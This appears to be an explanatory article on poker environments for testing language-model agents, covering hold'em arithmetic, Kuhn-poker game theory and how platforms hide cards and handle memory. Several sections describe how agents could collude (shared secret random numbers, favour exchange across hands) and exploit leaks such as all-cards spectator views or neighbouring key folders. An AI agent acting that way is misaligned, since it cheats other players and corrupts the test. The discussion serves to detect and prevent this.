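# Poker environments for testing how AI agents compete, coordinate and use information

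## How a poker room works as a test of AI agents

A poker environment for AI agents is software that seats several programs at a virtual table, deals them cards, describes the game to each program on its turn, and carries out the action it independently chooses. Researchers record every card, bet and chip, and often the agents' written reasons for their actions. They use these records to study how agents behave when they compete for the same chips and none can see the whole situation. Most of these experiments date from 2025 and 2026, and most of the agents are large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots.

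Poker suits this kind of test because players have to act without knowing each other's cards, whereas chess players see the same board. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) explains why this is hard. The right decision depends on what an opponent probably holds, which the opponent's past actions give clues about. But how to interpret those actions depends on what the opponent knows or guesses about the player's own cards, so each player has to consider the other's reasoning.

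### One hand, from the blinds to the showdown

The usual game is no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player receives two hole cards, which only that player can see, and five shared cards then appear face up in three stages. The player with the best five-card combination from their seven cards wins. The combinations, from lowest to highest, are a high card, a pair, two pair, three of a kind, a straight (five ranks in sequence), a flush (five cards of one suit), a full house (three of a kind plus a pair), four of a kind and a straight flush. "No-limit" means that a player may bet any amount up to all of their chips. A "hand" here means one complete deal, from the first forced bet to the award of the pot.

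In an example game, six agents have 200 chips each. Agent 6 has the dealer button, a marker that moves one seat after every hand. Agents 1 and 2, in the next two seats, must bet before they see any cards. Agent 1 posts a small blind of 1 chip, and Agent 2 posts a big blind of 2. All six agents can see the chip counts, the button and the blinds. The software then deals each agent its hole cards, which the other five cannot see.

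Agent 3 acts first and folds, giving up the hand. Agent 4 holds the ace of spades and the king of diamonds and raises to 6 chips. Agent 5 folds. Agent 6 holds the queen and jack of hearts and calls, matching the bet. Agent 1 folds and forfeits its 1 chip, and Agent 2 adds 4 chips to call. The pot now holds 19 chips. All the agents can see who raised, who called, for how much, and how many chips each agent has left. Each agent's cards remain private, and the folded cards will never be revealed.

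Three shared cards, called the flop, come next. They are the king of hearts, the seven of hearts and the two of clubs. Agent 2 checks, passing without a bet. Agent 4 bets 10, Agent 6 calls and Agent 2 folds, so the pot grows to 39. Agent 4 has a pair of kings, and Agent 6 has four hearts and needs a fifth for a flush, but each agent knows only its own hand.

The fourth shared card, the turn, is the four of spades. Agent 4 bets 10 again and Agent 6 calls, bringing the pot to 59. The last card, the river, is the three of hearts, which completes the flush. Agent 4 checks, Agent 6 bets 30, and Agent 4 calls. At the showdown, Agent 6 turns over its two hearts and collects 119 chips. Those two cards are now part of the public state, which is everything all players can see (shared cards, bets, stacks, positions and past actions). Under common card-room rules, Agent 4 may discard its losing cards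 without showing them.

*Game Simulation*, a guide to the poker code library PokerKit, describes how a programmer can automate the blinds, the dealing and the movement of chips, so that an agent makes only the betting decisions. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a study of the bluffing game Liar's Poker, notes that a large share of hold'em hands come down to two players after the opening round because most players fold. A six-seat table therefore yields fewer decisions among several players than its size suggests.

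### The price of a call, and the usual statistics

Agent 6's call on the turn shows the arithmetic behind most poker decisions. The pot held 39 chips, Agent 4's bet brought it to 49, and a call cost 10. Equity is the share of the pot that a player's cards would win on average if no more betting took place. If Agent 6 has equity *e*, it pays 10 chips for a share *e* of a 59-chip pot, and it gains on average when 59*e* is greater than 10. In general:

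required equity = call / (pot + call) = 10 / (49 + 10) = 16.9%

Players call this comparison pot odds. Agent 6 can see six cards, its own two and the four on the table, which leaves 46 unseen. Nine of those are hearts, so its chance of completing the flush is 9/46, or 19.6%. That is more than it needs to break even, so calling earns about 1.5 chips on average. Agent 4 could have made the call unprofitable by betting 30 instead. Agent 6 would then have needed a 30/99, or 30.3%, chance of winning to break even, and calling would have lost about 10.6 chips on average.

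The 19.6% figure depends on a guess that any heart wins and no other card does. The flush would lose to an opponent with the ace and another heart, and Agent 6 was already ahead if its opponent was bluffing with a ten and a nine. So a good player estimates equity against a range, which is the set of hands an opponent might hold, with a probability for each. Researchers can see Agent 4's two cards in the full log, which makes the figure 9/44, or 20.5%. The calculation also leaves out later betting, and in this hand Agent 6 won another 30 chips on the river.

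Equity is one of four statistics that recur in the literature. The other three appear below for this hand, with results in big blinds (bb), the customary unit. One big blind here is 2 chips.

| Agent | Result | Put chips in by choice? | Bets and raises / calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (small blind) | −0.5 bb | No | none |
| 2 (big blind) | −3 bb | Yes | 0/1 = 0 |
| 3 | 0 | No | none |
| 4 | −28 bb | Yes | 3/1 = 3.0 |
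| 5 | 0 | No | none |
| 6 (button) | +31.5 bb | Yes | 1/3 = 0.33 |

The win rate, bb/100, is the number of big blinds won or lost per 100 hands. Agent 6's rate on this one hand is 3,150 bb/100, which is absurdly high and shows how little a single result means. For scale, professionals beat a program named Claudico by 9.1 bb/100 in 2015, a margin that Moravčík and colleagues describe as huge. (They write it as 91 mbb/g, thousandths of a big blind per game, and 10 mbb/g equals 1 bb/100.) An agent that folded every hand would lose 75 bb/100 at a table of two and 25 bb/100 at a table of six, just by paying the blinds.

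VPIP, short for "voluntarily put in pot", is the share of hands in which a player puts money in by choice. Agent 1's blind does not count, because the rules forced it. The aggression factor is the number of bets and raises divided by the number of calls. Together, the two measures describe how often an agent enters a hand and whether it then tends to bet and raise or to call. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) seated seven language models together for 1,000 hands and found aggression factors from 0.69 for Kimi K2 to 3.34 for Grok 4. Its VPIP figures need more care, because it reports 14.8% overall for Gemini 3.1 Pro but at least 26% in every seat, and both cannot be right.

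### Competition, coordination, information and timing

**Competition** is the attempt to win chips from the others at the table. It is the easiest of the four to score, since one agent's gain equals the others' losses. Agent 6's 63 chips came from Agent 4 (56), Agent 2 (6) and Agent 1 (1). Scoring it accurately is harder because luck affects the result. The river card decided this pot, and Agent 6 could not control which card came.

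**Coordination** is play in which agents' actions depend on one another to their joint benefit, with or without an agreement. Dependence alone is not enough, because every call depends on another player's bet. In the worked hand, Agents 4 and 6 together won the 7 chips that Agents 1 and 2 lost. If one owner ran both Agents 4 and 6, that owner would not care which of them won the pot, and their bets on the flop, which pushed Agent 2 out, would have helped them both. But those bets also make sense for two honest players, one with a pair of kings and the other with a good draw, so the record of a single hand cannot show whether the agents were coordinating. Coordination at the expense of others is called collusion when the players involved are supposed to compete, and researchers have built separate tests for it.

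Gaining in this way requires at least three players. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) contrasts poker with the party game Werewolf, stating that the challenge in poker is to quantify uncertainty, not to build alliances. That is true of the two-player format Google chose for its tournament, but it may not be true at a table of six.

**Information use** means drawing on one's own cards and the public record without giving too much away. When the third heart fell and Agent 6, which had called twice, suddenly bet 30, Agent 4 had evidence of a flush, and one can ask whether its call took that evidence into account. If Agent 6 bet in such spots only with a flush, attentive opponents would learn to fold and its flushes would win no more chips, so it must sometimes make the same bet with a weak hand. Private information can also include more than the cards. In *Poker Arena*,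 each model is told in its prompt that opponents can see all its actions but not its reasoning, and its notes are private too.

**Timing** is when an agent acts or speaks. The rules fix the order of turns, so at most tables an agent controls only how long it takes to act. In rooms with a chat channel, it also chooses when to post a message. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes bet sizing and timing as the only channels of communication between players at a poker table. A long pause before a call might reveal a hard decision, but with a language model it might equally reflect a slow server. Taking too long can also lose an agent chips directly. Singla and colleagues allowed 120 seconds per decision, after which the software folded for the agent. Under that rule, Agent 6 would have lost a pot it went on to win if it had answered late on the turn.

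### What many hands add to one

A session is a run of consecutive hands played by the same agents at one table. If nothing carries over from one hand to the next, the session is only a set of separate hands. This is the case in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), where the model chooses each action using only its cards, the shared cards, the positions, stacks and bets, and a list of legal actions. This design can measure how a model treats risk over many deals, but the model can't learn about its opponents from earlier hands. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) describes an environment with two kinds of memory, one for the actions within the current hand and one for statistics on behaviour across hands. A persistent room is a table where chips, memory or identities carry over between hands.

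In *Poker Arena*, each model can keep notes on its opponents in a private notebook of up to 16,000 characters, which it may revise after every hand. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 held the ace and queen of hearts and faced a raise from Grok 4. In its reasoning, Claude cited a note that Grok 4 tends to fold to a re-raise. It re-raised, and Grok 4 folded. Singla and colleagues present this as the memory working as intended. The hand is a fair illustration of that, but weak evidence that the note changed Claude's play. Ace-queen of one suit is strong enough that a model without notes might have made the same play, and checking this would require replaying the same hand with an empty notebook. Singla and colleagues also trace the note to earlier sessions, which is puzzling because they say every session in the main experiment began with an empty notebook.

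Each agent also acquires a reputation as the others watch it play. If Agent 6 shows down a bluff in hand 12, the others may call its bets more often in hand 30, which would hurt its later bluffs but help it win more with strong hands. A far-sighted agent would consider this when deciding whether to bluff. *Poker Arena* invites such reasoning by including each agent's own VPIP and aggression factor in its prompt as its "table image".

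Reciprocity also depends on future hands. Suppose Agent 6 had checked its flush on the river and spared Agent 4 a loss of 30 chips. Within that hand, Agent 6 would only have given up chips it could have won. It could benefit only if Agent 4 later did the same in return, which requires the two to meet again and recognise each other. A test for reciprocity therefore needs stable names or aliases, memory, and enough hands for a favour to be returned.

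### General models and specialised programs

Two kinds of program can play at these tables. A specialised poker program calculates its strategy from the rules of the game. Many use counterfactual regret minimisation, in which the program repeatedly plays against itself and shifts towards the actions that would have worked better. DeepStack, for instance, calculates a probability at each turn for every action it considers, for every pair of cards it might hold. A language model doesn't calculate a strategy this way unless it does so through written reasoning. It learned from text, reads a written description of the table, and writes a reply, which a layer of software (the harness) turns into a legal action. Researchers can read DeepStack's mixture of bluffs and bets on strong hands directly from its output, but they have to infer a language model's mixture from many samples of its play.

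In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues ask language models to write poker bots, which then play one another at six-player tables. The results reflect how well a model can devise and program a strategy before the game begins, but they don't show how the same model would play if it had to respond to opponents' bets itself.

Specialised programs beat top professionals at poker before 2020. *SpinGPT* (2025) describes how DeepStack and Libratus won in the two-player game, and how Pluribus won in the six-player game in 2019. The interest now is in how general models behave, since they were not built for poker and people already use them for many other tasks.

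Today's language models also play far worse than dedicated engines because, as Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains, they do not specialise in any game. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) lets developers measure that gap by connecting an agent to a specialised program that has outplayed Slumbot, a past winner of the Annual Computer Poker Competition. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports that language models failed to compete with traditional poker algorithms because they repeatedly relied on rules of thumb, misread facts of the game and acted against their own reasoning. The last flaw matters most for anyone who studies strategy through such logs, because when a model explains a fold and then calls, the log contains conflicting evidence of its strategy, and only the call affected the game.

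## What game theory predicts at tables of two and of more players

Hold'em is too large to solve by hand, so game theorists also study much smaller versions of poker. The best known is Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950. It has only three cards and one betting round, but a good player still has to bluff. Its exact solution shows what a perfect strategy guarantees against one opponent, and a version with one more player and one more card shows how much of that guarantee remains against two.

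### Kuhn poker with two players

Two players each put one chip (an ante) into the pot and receive one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The third card stays face down. The first player checks or bets one chip. If it bets, the second player folds or calls. If it checks, the second player can also check or can bet one chip, and after a bet the first player folds or calls. If neither player folds, the higher card wins at the showdown. Each player ends the hand one or two chips up or down.

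Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker holds the queen, checks, and then faces a bet. The player can't tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king. These two situations form an information set, a group of situations that look the same to the player who has to act. A player can't act differently in situations it can't tell apart, so a strategy gives one set of probabilities for each information set. Each player has six information sets, two for each card, so six probabilities describe a whole strategy.

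A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no single player gains by deviating alone. If *u* is a player's average result, *s* its equilibrium strategy and *t* the strategies of everyone else, then for every alternative strategy *s′*:

u(s′, t) ≤ u(s, t)

Kuhn poker has infinitely many equilibria, which differ only in how the first player acts. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a study of a poker agent that learns to exploit weak play, describes them with a single number α, the first player's bluffing rate, which ranges from 0 to 1/3.

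| Decision | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player bets at the start | α | 0 | 3α |
| First player checks, then calls a bet | 0 | α + 1/3 | 1 |
| Second player calls a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Second player bets after a check | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Pot odds explain these numbers. The first player bets with a king three times as often as with a jack, so a second player who calls with the queen wins one time in four. The pot holds 3 chips and the call costs 1, so the required equity is 1/(3 + 1), also one in four, and calling does exactly as well as folding. The second player's calls balance the first player's bluffs. Because the second player calls with the queen a third of the time, bluffing with the jack loses 1 chip on average, the same as checking and giving up. A bet still reveals information, which researchers can measure in bits, because it tells a player with the queen that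 the chance of a king has risen from 1/2 to 3/4.

At equilibrium, the first player loses an average of 1 chip with the jack and 1/3 of a chip with the queen, and wins an average of 7/6 chips with the king. The mean of the three, −1/18, is the value of the game to the first player for any α. The first player therefore loses about 5.6 chips per 100 hands on average. *AlphaExploitem* assigns seats at random for each hand in its experiments, so this disadvantage cancels out and the break-even result is zero.

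### What a mistake costs

A first player who never bluffs but otherwise follows the equilibrium with α = 1/3 bets every king, checks every jack and queen, and calls with two-thirds of its queens. The next table gives the second player's average winnings for each possible deal, first with its equilibrium strategy and then with a best response, the strategy that wins the most against this opponent.

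| First player's card / second player's card | Equilibrium strategy | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Jack / queen | +1 | +1 |
| Jack / king | +1 | +1 |
| Queen / jack | −1 | −1 |
| Queen / king | +5/3 | +5/3 |
| King / jack | −1 | −1 |
| King / queen | −4/3 | −1 |
| Average | +1/18 | +1/9 |

The second player's best response is to fold the queen to every bet, since a bet now always means a king. This doubles the second player's winnings, from 1/18 to 1/9 of a chip per hand. A strategy's exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent would win against it than in equilibrium play, so this first player's exploitability is 1/9 − 1/18 = 1/18 of a chip per hand.

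The equilibrium strategy wins only 1/18 per hand here, the same as against a perfect opponent. It still calls with a third of its queens and loses to kings when it does, so it gains nothing from the first player's failure to bluff. But an agent that exploits an opponent, as the best response does, gives up some of its own protection. If the first player notices that the second player now folds every queen, it can bluff with every jack, check its kings, and win 1/9 per hand instead of losing.

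That protection is complete when there are only two players. By the definition of equilibrium, the first player can't do better than −1/18 against the second player's equilibrium strategy, and whatever one player loses, the other wins. The second player therefore earns at least 1/18 against any opponent, even one who knows its strategy in full. By the same reasoning, the first player's equilibrium strategy guarantees it at least −1/18. This is also why the choice of α doesn't matter, since all of the first player's equilibrium strategies give the same result against the second player's.

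### Why the guarantee fails with three players

The argument above assumes that only one other player can receive the chips. In a three-player equilibrium, it remains true that nobody gains by deviating alone. But an opponent can deviate without reducing its own winnings and still greatly reduce another player's, because the third player gains what that player loses. Two opponents can also deviate together, which the definition of equilibrium doesn't cover.

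Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, found a case where the first of these happens. Their game adds an ace to the deck and a third player. Everyone antes one chip and receives one of the four cards, and once a player bets a chip, each of the others must fold or call. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) counts 48 information sets and 601 points in the full tree of possible hands. The game is tiny compared with hold'em, but Szafron and colleagues needed formulas with hundreds of terms to prove that their strategies are equilibria.

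In all of these equilibria the first player checks. The second player may then bluff with a jack or a queen. Let β be the rate at which it does so (the higher of the two, if it bluffs more with one card than the other). It can be anything from 0 to 1/4, and the average results in chips per hand are:

- first player: −(1/2 + β)/24
- second player: −1/48
- third player: (1 + β)/24

β doesn't affect the second player's result, but it does affect the other two players' results. If the second player never bluffs, the first player loses 1/48 of a chip per hand. If the second player bluffs at the maximum rate and adjusts its other bets and calls to match, the first player loses 1/32 of a chip per hand and the third player gains the extra 1/96. Over 3,000 hands, that difference moves about 31 chips from the first player to the third. The first player can't prevent this because these equilibria leave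 it no choices.

Szafron and colleagues point out that an earlier poker textbook contains a scenario built to have this property, whereas here it arises from ordinary rules. Billingham (2017), in *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, found the same freedom in an even smaller three-player game when the pot is large enough. The property is therefore not unique to one set of rules, though neither result shows how common it is in full-scale poker.

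A player can also lose by following an equilibrium strategy when the other players' strategies come from different equilibria. In an example from Szafron and colleagues, all three players use strategies from the family, but the second and third have chosen theirs from different equilibria. The second player then loses 1/32 per hand, 1.5 times its loss in any of the equilibria. It could limit this loss to 1/48 by bluffing equally often with the jack and the queen, but only if the other two also use strategies from the family, which a weak player might not do.

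For these reasons, exploitability can't be applied unchanged to larger tables. With two players, it is a property of one strategy, measured against a known value. With three, a strategy's result depends on two other strategies, and there may be no single value to compare it with. An equilibrium is also hard to find. Researchers have efficient methods for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but know of none that works for all games with three or more players. Szafron and colleagues estimate that three-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes, has 5 × 10¹⁷ information sets.

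Equilibrium-like strategies can still work well at larger tables. Szafron and colleagues note that counterfactual regret minimisation, the self-play method behind many poker programs, is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with three players, but it produced the winning strategies in three-player hold'em events at the Annual Computer Poker Competition. There is no proof, however, that such a strategy will perform well whoever the opponents are.

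### Opponent modelling against equilibrium strategies

If equilibrium play guarantees so little at a table of three, an agent might do better by studying its opponents. *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick, 2022) tested this in three-player Kuhn poker. The agent plays an equilibrium strategy for its first 100 hands while it watches the others. It keeps a separate model of each opponent in each seat. Each model starts as ten random variations on an equilibrium strategy, and after every hand the agent gives more weight to the variations that fit what it saw. As in ordinary poker, it sees an opponent's card only at a showdown. From hand 101, it plays a best response to its current models.

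The field consisted of this agent, ten programs that students had written for a class, and three equilibrium strategies from Szafron and colleagues' family. Every possible trio played ten matches of 3,000 hands in each of its six seating orders, for a total of 180,000 hands. Each order used the same cards so that luck largely cancelled out.

The opponent modeller won 48 thousandths of a chip per hand. The equilibrium strategies with β at 0, 1/8 and 1/4 won 37, 35 and 30, and came second, third and sixth out of fourteen. With standard errors between 0.4 and 0.6, luck is a very unlikely explanation for the modeller's lead. (As printed, the strategy with β = 1/4 always calls an opening bet with the king from the second seat. Szafron and colleagues' conditions allow at most 15/16, so strictly speaking only the other two belong to the family.)

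The result depends heavily on the agent's starting models of its opponents. When Ganzfried and colleagues replaced the equilibrium-based models with ones centred on random play, the agent lost 0.054 chips per hand and finished second to last. In the successful run, the starting models were centred on the equilibrium strategy with β = 1/8, which one of the opponents also played. The agent therefore began with a nearly correct model of that opponent and a fairly good one of the other two equilibrium players. It would be useful to know how the agent does when its starting models are reasonable but wrong for every opponent.

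The weakest student program lost 172 thousandths of a chip per hand, 63% of all the chips that the losing agents lost, so much of the ranking reflects how efficiently each agent took chips from one very poor player. An equilibrium strategy is not designed to exploit weak opponents, and without such a player the modeller's advantage might shrink or vanish. Still, the experiment shows that exact equilibrium play need not come first at a table of three, even over a very large number of hands.

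### What a coalition can win

Two players at a table of three can also form a team, sharing their winnings and playing against the third. Celli and Gatti (2017), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, distinguish such teams by whether their members can communicate both before and during play, only before play, or not at all.

One of their examples shows how much a prior agreement can help a team. An adversary secretly picks one of two options, and each of two teammates then picks one without seeing what the others picked. The team scores 1 if both teammates match the adversary and 0 otherwise. If each teammate tosses their own coin, both match a quarter of the time, and no other way of choosing independently guarantees more. If they agree beforehand to follow a single coin toss, they always pick the same option and match the adversary half of the time. The agreement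 doubles their average score, although neither teammate has learned anything about the adversary's choice. It works only if the adversary doesn't see the coin.

A team equilibrium with prior agreement applies this idea to a whole game. Before each hand, the teammates draw a joint plan at random from a list, using probabilities agreed in advance. The plan specifies what each of them does in every information set. After the draw, they can communicate only through the checks, bets and folds that everyone sees. They choose the list and the probabilities to maximize their combined winnings against an opponent who knows both, but not which plan they drew, and who plays the best response. In a poker environment, two agents whose prompts contain the same secret random number could in principle coordinate in this way without exchanging a message, so removing the chat channel would not prevent it.

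*Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2020) calculates the exact value of such an agreement in several small games. One is the same four-card, three-player Kuhn poker that Szafron and colleagues solved, so the two sets of results can be compared. All figures are the lone player's average result in chips per hand.

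| Lone player's seat | In the known equilibria | Best it can secure against a coalition |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.0313 to −0.0208 | −0.0379 |
| Second | −0.0208 | −0.0265 |
| Third | +0.0417 to +0.0521 | +0.0417 |

Averaged over the three seats, the lone player loses about 0.0076 chips per hand, or 23 chips in a 3,000-hand match. It would break even if all three players used the same equilibrium strategies and took turns in each seat.

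Most of the coalition's winnings don't require a joint plan. When the lone player sits first, its two opponents randomise independently and still take 0.0313 in the equilibrium with the most bluffing, so the shared draw can add at most 0.0066. When the lone player sits third, the draw adds nothing, because the second player can hold the lone player to 0.0417 by never bluffing.

The coalition's plans can also be simple. Farina and colleagues studied joint plans in which one teammate follows fixed rules and the other randomises on its own. The coalition needs only two such plans to choose from when the lone player sits first, and three when the lone player sits second.

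Kuhn poker may understate the danger because its hands are so short. Farina and colleagues also solved a three-player version of Leduc poker, which has nine cards, two betting rounds and one shared card. In this game the coalition makes a profit whichever seats it holds, winning about 0.30 chips per hand on average over the seats. That is some 40 times as much as in Kuhn poker, although the bets are only two to four times as large.

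Teammates who can communicate during the hand do at least as well as those who can't, since they can ignore any information that doesn't help. *Team Belief DAG* (2022) observes that if two colluding players secretly show each other their cards, they amount to one player holding both hands. Communication also makes the best strategy easier to calculate. Celli and Gatti give an efficient method for teams that communicate throughout, and prove that the problem is hard for teams that can only agree beforehand.

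### Why repetition matters only with a third player

Two poker players who only want to win each other's chips have nothing to gain from reciprocity, however often they meet. Whatever one wins, the other loses, over one hand or many. Each can also secure the value of the game in every hand by playing its equilibrium strategy, regardless of what happened before. Neither would accept less than that over a session, so neither can get more. A player who checks a winning hand to spare the other a chip can at best get that chip back later.

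This conclusion holds only if the agents care about nothing but chips. If the house takes a percentage of each pot, for example, two players can both save money by keeping the pots small. A prompt that rewards an agent for surviving many hands could have a similar effect. Repeated play gives each player more time to find the other's mistakes, but this intensifies the competition without creating a common interest.

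With three players, two of them can gain together because somebody else pays. The freedom that Szafron and colleagues discovered shows how little this requires. Suppose agents A, B and C play three-player Kuhn poker and move round the table after each hand. If everyone bluffs from the second seat at the middle rate, β = 1/8, all three break even over three hands. Now A and B start to do each other favours:

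1. A sits first, B second and C third. B doesn't bluff, so A loses as little as possible.
2. B sits first, C second and A third. C bluffs at the middle rate, as before.
3. C sits first, A second and B third. A bluffs at the maximum rate, which moves chips from C to B.

Over the three hands C now loses 1/96 of a chip, and A and B win 1/192 each. Granting a favour doesn't worsen A's or B's own result in that hand. All three agents play equilibrium strategies throughout, so C can't improve its result in any hand by changing only its play in that hand. The arrangement can last until the final hand of a session, because even near the end an agent gains nothing by withholding a favour.

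Theory doesn't predict that A and B will do this, or that they will be the pair that does. C can also offer a favour, because whenever it sits second it decides how many chips pass between A and B, so it could reward either of them for changing sides. Billingham also remarks that this freedom could have interesting consequences in repeated play, and an experiment with agents that remember one another would be a natural way to look for them.

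By the figures above, a fully coordinated coalition wins 0.0227 chips over three hands, compared with 0.0104 for one that relies on free favours. The extra winnings are less secure because one partner may have to accept a worse result in a particular hand to benefit the pair. This does not matter to partners who pool their winnings and losses, but independent agents would have to rely on each other to return the favour.

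### What an experimenter can infer from chips won

The inferences below assume enough hands to rule out luck. At a table of two with balanced seats, an agent that loses chips on average has a flaw in its strategy, because equilibrium play would at least have broken even. Its exploitability is at least as large as its average loss. The winner's strategy may be just as flawed, because the result shows only that this opponent didn't exploit its mistakes. Breaking even against an equilibrium program is also weaker evidence of skill than it appears. The first player who never bluffs would pass that test, yet a best-responding opponent would take twice as much from it as the equilibrium program does.

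An agent at a three-player table can lose chips without making a mistake. In three-player Kuhn poker, the first player may lose an average of 1/48 or 1/32 of a chip per hand, depending on how often the second player bluffs, even if all three play perfectly. An agent's win rate at such a table therefore depends on its opponents, and the same agent could rank differently against others.

Winnings alone are poor evidence of coordination. If the third player wins more than expected, the second player may be helping it deliberately or may just have settled on a high bluffing rate. The second player's own results are the same either way, so collusion detectors have to use data on actions as well as winnings. An experimenter could check whether the second player bluffs more when a particular agent sits third, and whether the pattern disappears when the agents play under new names.

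In a game small enough to solve, a player's losses can reveal that its opponents are communicating. When two players team up against the third in three-player Kuhn poker, the third has a strategy that limits its average loss to 0.0076 chips per hand. This limit holds however carefully the pair planned beforehand, provided they exchange no information during the hand except through their bets. An experimenter could have a program play this strategy against two agents. If the program's average loss exceeded the limit over a long enough run, the agents would have to be passing information to each other outside the betting.

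## How the environments control what agents see and remember

Before concluding that two agents are passing information to each other, an experimenter has to rule out that the software is leaking it. The server that runs the table must know every card, but each agent may learn only what the rules allow. Designers also decide what carries over from one hand to the next and what the agents read before they act. These choices differ between environments, so similar results can measure different things.

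### One decision, step by step

In the example hand, Agent 4 bets 10 chips on the turn, and Agent 6 must respond with the queen and jack of hearts. The software then goes through seven steps:

1. The server holds the full state: all twelve hole cards, the four shared cards, the rest of the deck in order, every stack, and the pot of 49 chips.
2. It makes a filtered copy for Agent 6, with that agent's two hearts and the public state. The copy leaves out the other ten hole cards and the undealt deck, including the three of hearts that will fall on the river.
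3. The harness writes the copy out as text and sends it to the language model as a prompt.
4. The model replies, and the harness extracts an action and, for a raise, an amount.
5. The server checks the action against the rules. Agent 6 may fold, call 10 chips, or raise to at least 20.
6. Agent 6 calls, so the server moves 10 chips to the pot and deals the river.
7. The server logs the action, usually with the model's written reasoning.

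*TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a library of text-based games for language models, reduces this cycle to three commands in a loop. The first fetches the observation for the player whose turn it is, the second passes it to the agent, and the third carries out the agent's action.

Extracting the action from a model's reply can go wrong even when the model knows the rules. If Agent 6 replies "raise 15", it may mean a total of 15 chips, which is illegal, or 15 more than Agent 4's bet, which is legal. In Poker Arena, Singla and colleagues have the model fill in fixed fields for the action and a whole-number amount, but the amount can still be ambiguous. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it was raising to 800 chips, but the log records a raise of 700, apparently because Claude had already posted a big blind of 100.

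*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-player poker environment on Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions. The environment shows models each hand in the notation of the online card room PokerStars, which gives both the size of a raise and the resulting total bet ("raises 4 to 6"). Models have probably seen this notation often in training, so a bad decision is less likely to come from misreading the table.

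### Where hidden cards can leak

The filter keeps cards hidden only if agents have no other way to see them, such as by reading the log. Game Arena saves a snapshot of the complete game state at every turn. Researchers need these snapshots for replays, but a player who could read them during the game would see both hands.

The platform's Werewolf environment, an eight-player game of secret roles, shows one way to prevent this. Each log entry specifies who may see it, and a central component sends each agent only the entries it may read. In poker, the entry recording Agent 4's ace and king would go only to Agent 4, while the entry for its bet would go to everyone. Designers can also store hole cards separately from the public state, so that a faulty request for the public state can't return them.

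Error messages can also reveal hidden information, because one written for debugging may print the server's full state. When a model gives an invalid reply, Game Arena asks it to try again and gives it only minimal feedback.

Guertler and colleagues observed that some reasoning models revealed their own cards or roles during play. Poker Arena keeps reasoning private, so the hand history in each agent's prompt includes its own earlier reasoning but not its opponents'.

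Broadcasting games is also a risk, since an agent could watch the table it is playing at. dev.fun, a company that runs online contests between agents for prize money, requires each poker agent to send a short message with every action explaining its reading of the hand. To stop opponents from using these messages during the hand, dev.fun broadcasts its tables one hand late. The messages still appear in the replay afterwards, so an agent that truthfully explains a bluff in one hand may help its opponents in the next.

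Agent Casino, a public poker room for AI agents, seems to have a weaker defence. ClawHub's *agentcasino*, a set of instructions that agents can install to play there, describes a server that shows each agent the game from its own perspective. A secret key identifies the agent, and a separate read-only key is safe to share. But Agent Casino also advertises live spectating with all cards visible. The link to watch a game requires only a player's ID, and the game state appears to list the ID of everyone at the table. Unless the operators restrict the spectator view, any agent could use it to see its opponents' cards.

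No filter can keep agents' information separate if their shared owner wants to combine it. The Agent Casino instructions include a script that starts all of a user's saved agents in the same room. The agents' secret keys are in neighbouring folders, so a program that can read those folders can request each agent's cards in turn. In its separate two-player competition, dev.fun runs each submitted agent in an isolated container so that agents don't share stored data. This prevents them from sharing information through files, but two agents could still follow a plan that their owner wrote into both before the game.

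### What carries over: chips, memory and identity

Designers can decide separately whether chips, memory and identity carry over from one hand to the next. For example, players in three-player Kuhn poker can exchange favours only if they remember and recognise each other, but the exchange would work equally well if everyone received a fresh stack for each hand.

Game Arena resets both players' stacks to 100 big blinds before every hand. Softmax, which hosts online competitions between AI agents, also gives every seat the same stack for each hand in its OS Poker environment. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), a benchmark that compared 17 language models at ten-seat tables, stacks carry over for 100 hands, and a player who loses all their chips sits out the rest of the game.

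Whether stacks reset between hands can change the correct decision. Suppose an opponent bets all-in for 100 bb and the agent has 51% equity. Ignoring the blinds, a call gains 0.51 × 200 − 100 = 2 bb on average, so the agent should call if stacks reset. Now suppose 80 hands remain in a Vals AI game and the agent expects to win 10 bb/100, or 8 bb over those hands. A 49% chance of missing them lowers its expected winnings by 3.9 bb, which is more than the call gains, so the agent should fold (if a larger stack wouldn't raise its later win rate). Resetting stacks isolates the quality of each decision, but it doesn't test how an agent manages a limited bankroll.

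Poker Arena puts agents under increasing pressure by raising the blinds every five hands of a 20-hand session. Each agent starts with 1,000 chips, which are worth 100 big blinds at first but only 10 in the last five hands. With so few big blinds, players often have to choose between going all-in and folding before the flop. A session therefore tests both deep-stack and short-stack play, which require rather different skills.

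**Memory.** In Game Arena, the prompt contains the full text of every earlier hand in the 100-hand session. In Poker Arena, models rely on their own notebooks, where Singla and colleagues tell them to record opponents' habits and leave out details such as specific cards and pot sizes. Poker Arena therefore tests note-taking as well as poker, while Game Arena tests whether a model can find useful patterns in a long record. Poker Arena also stops memory updates once a session has spent $20 on them, so the price of running a model could in principle affect how much it remembers.

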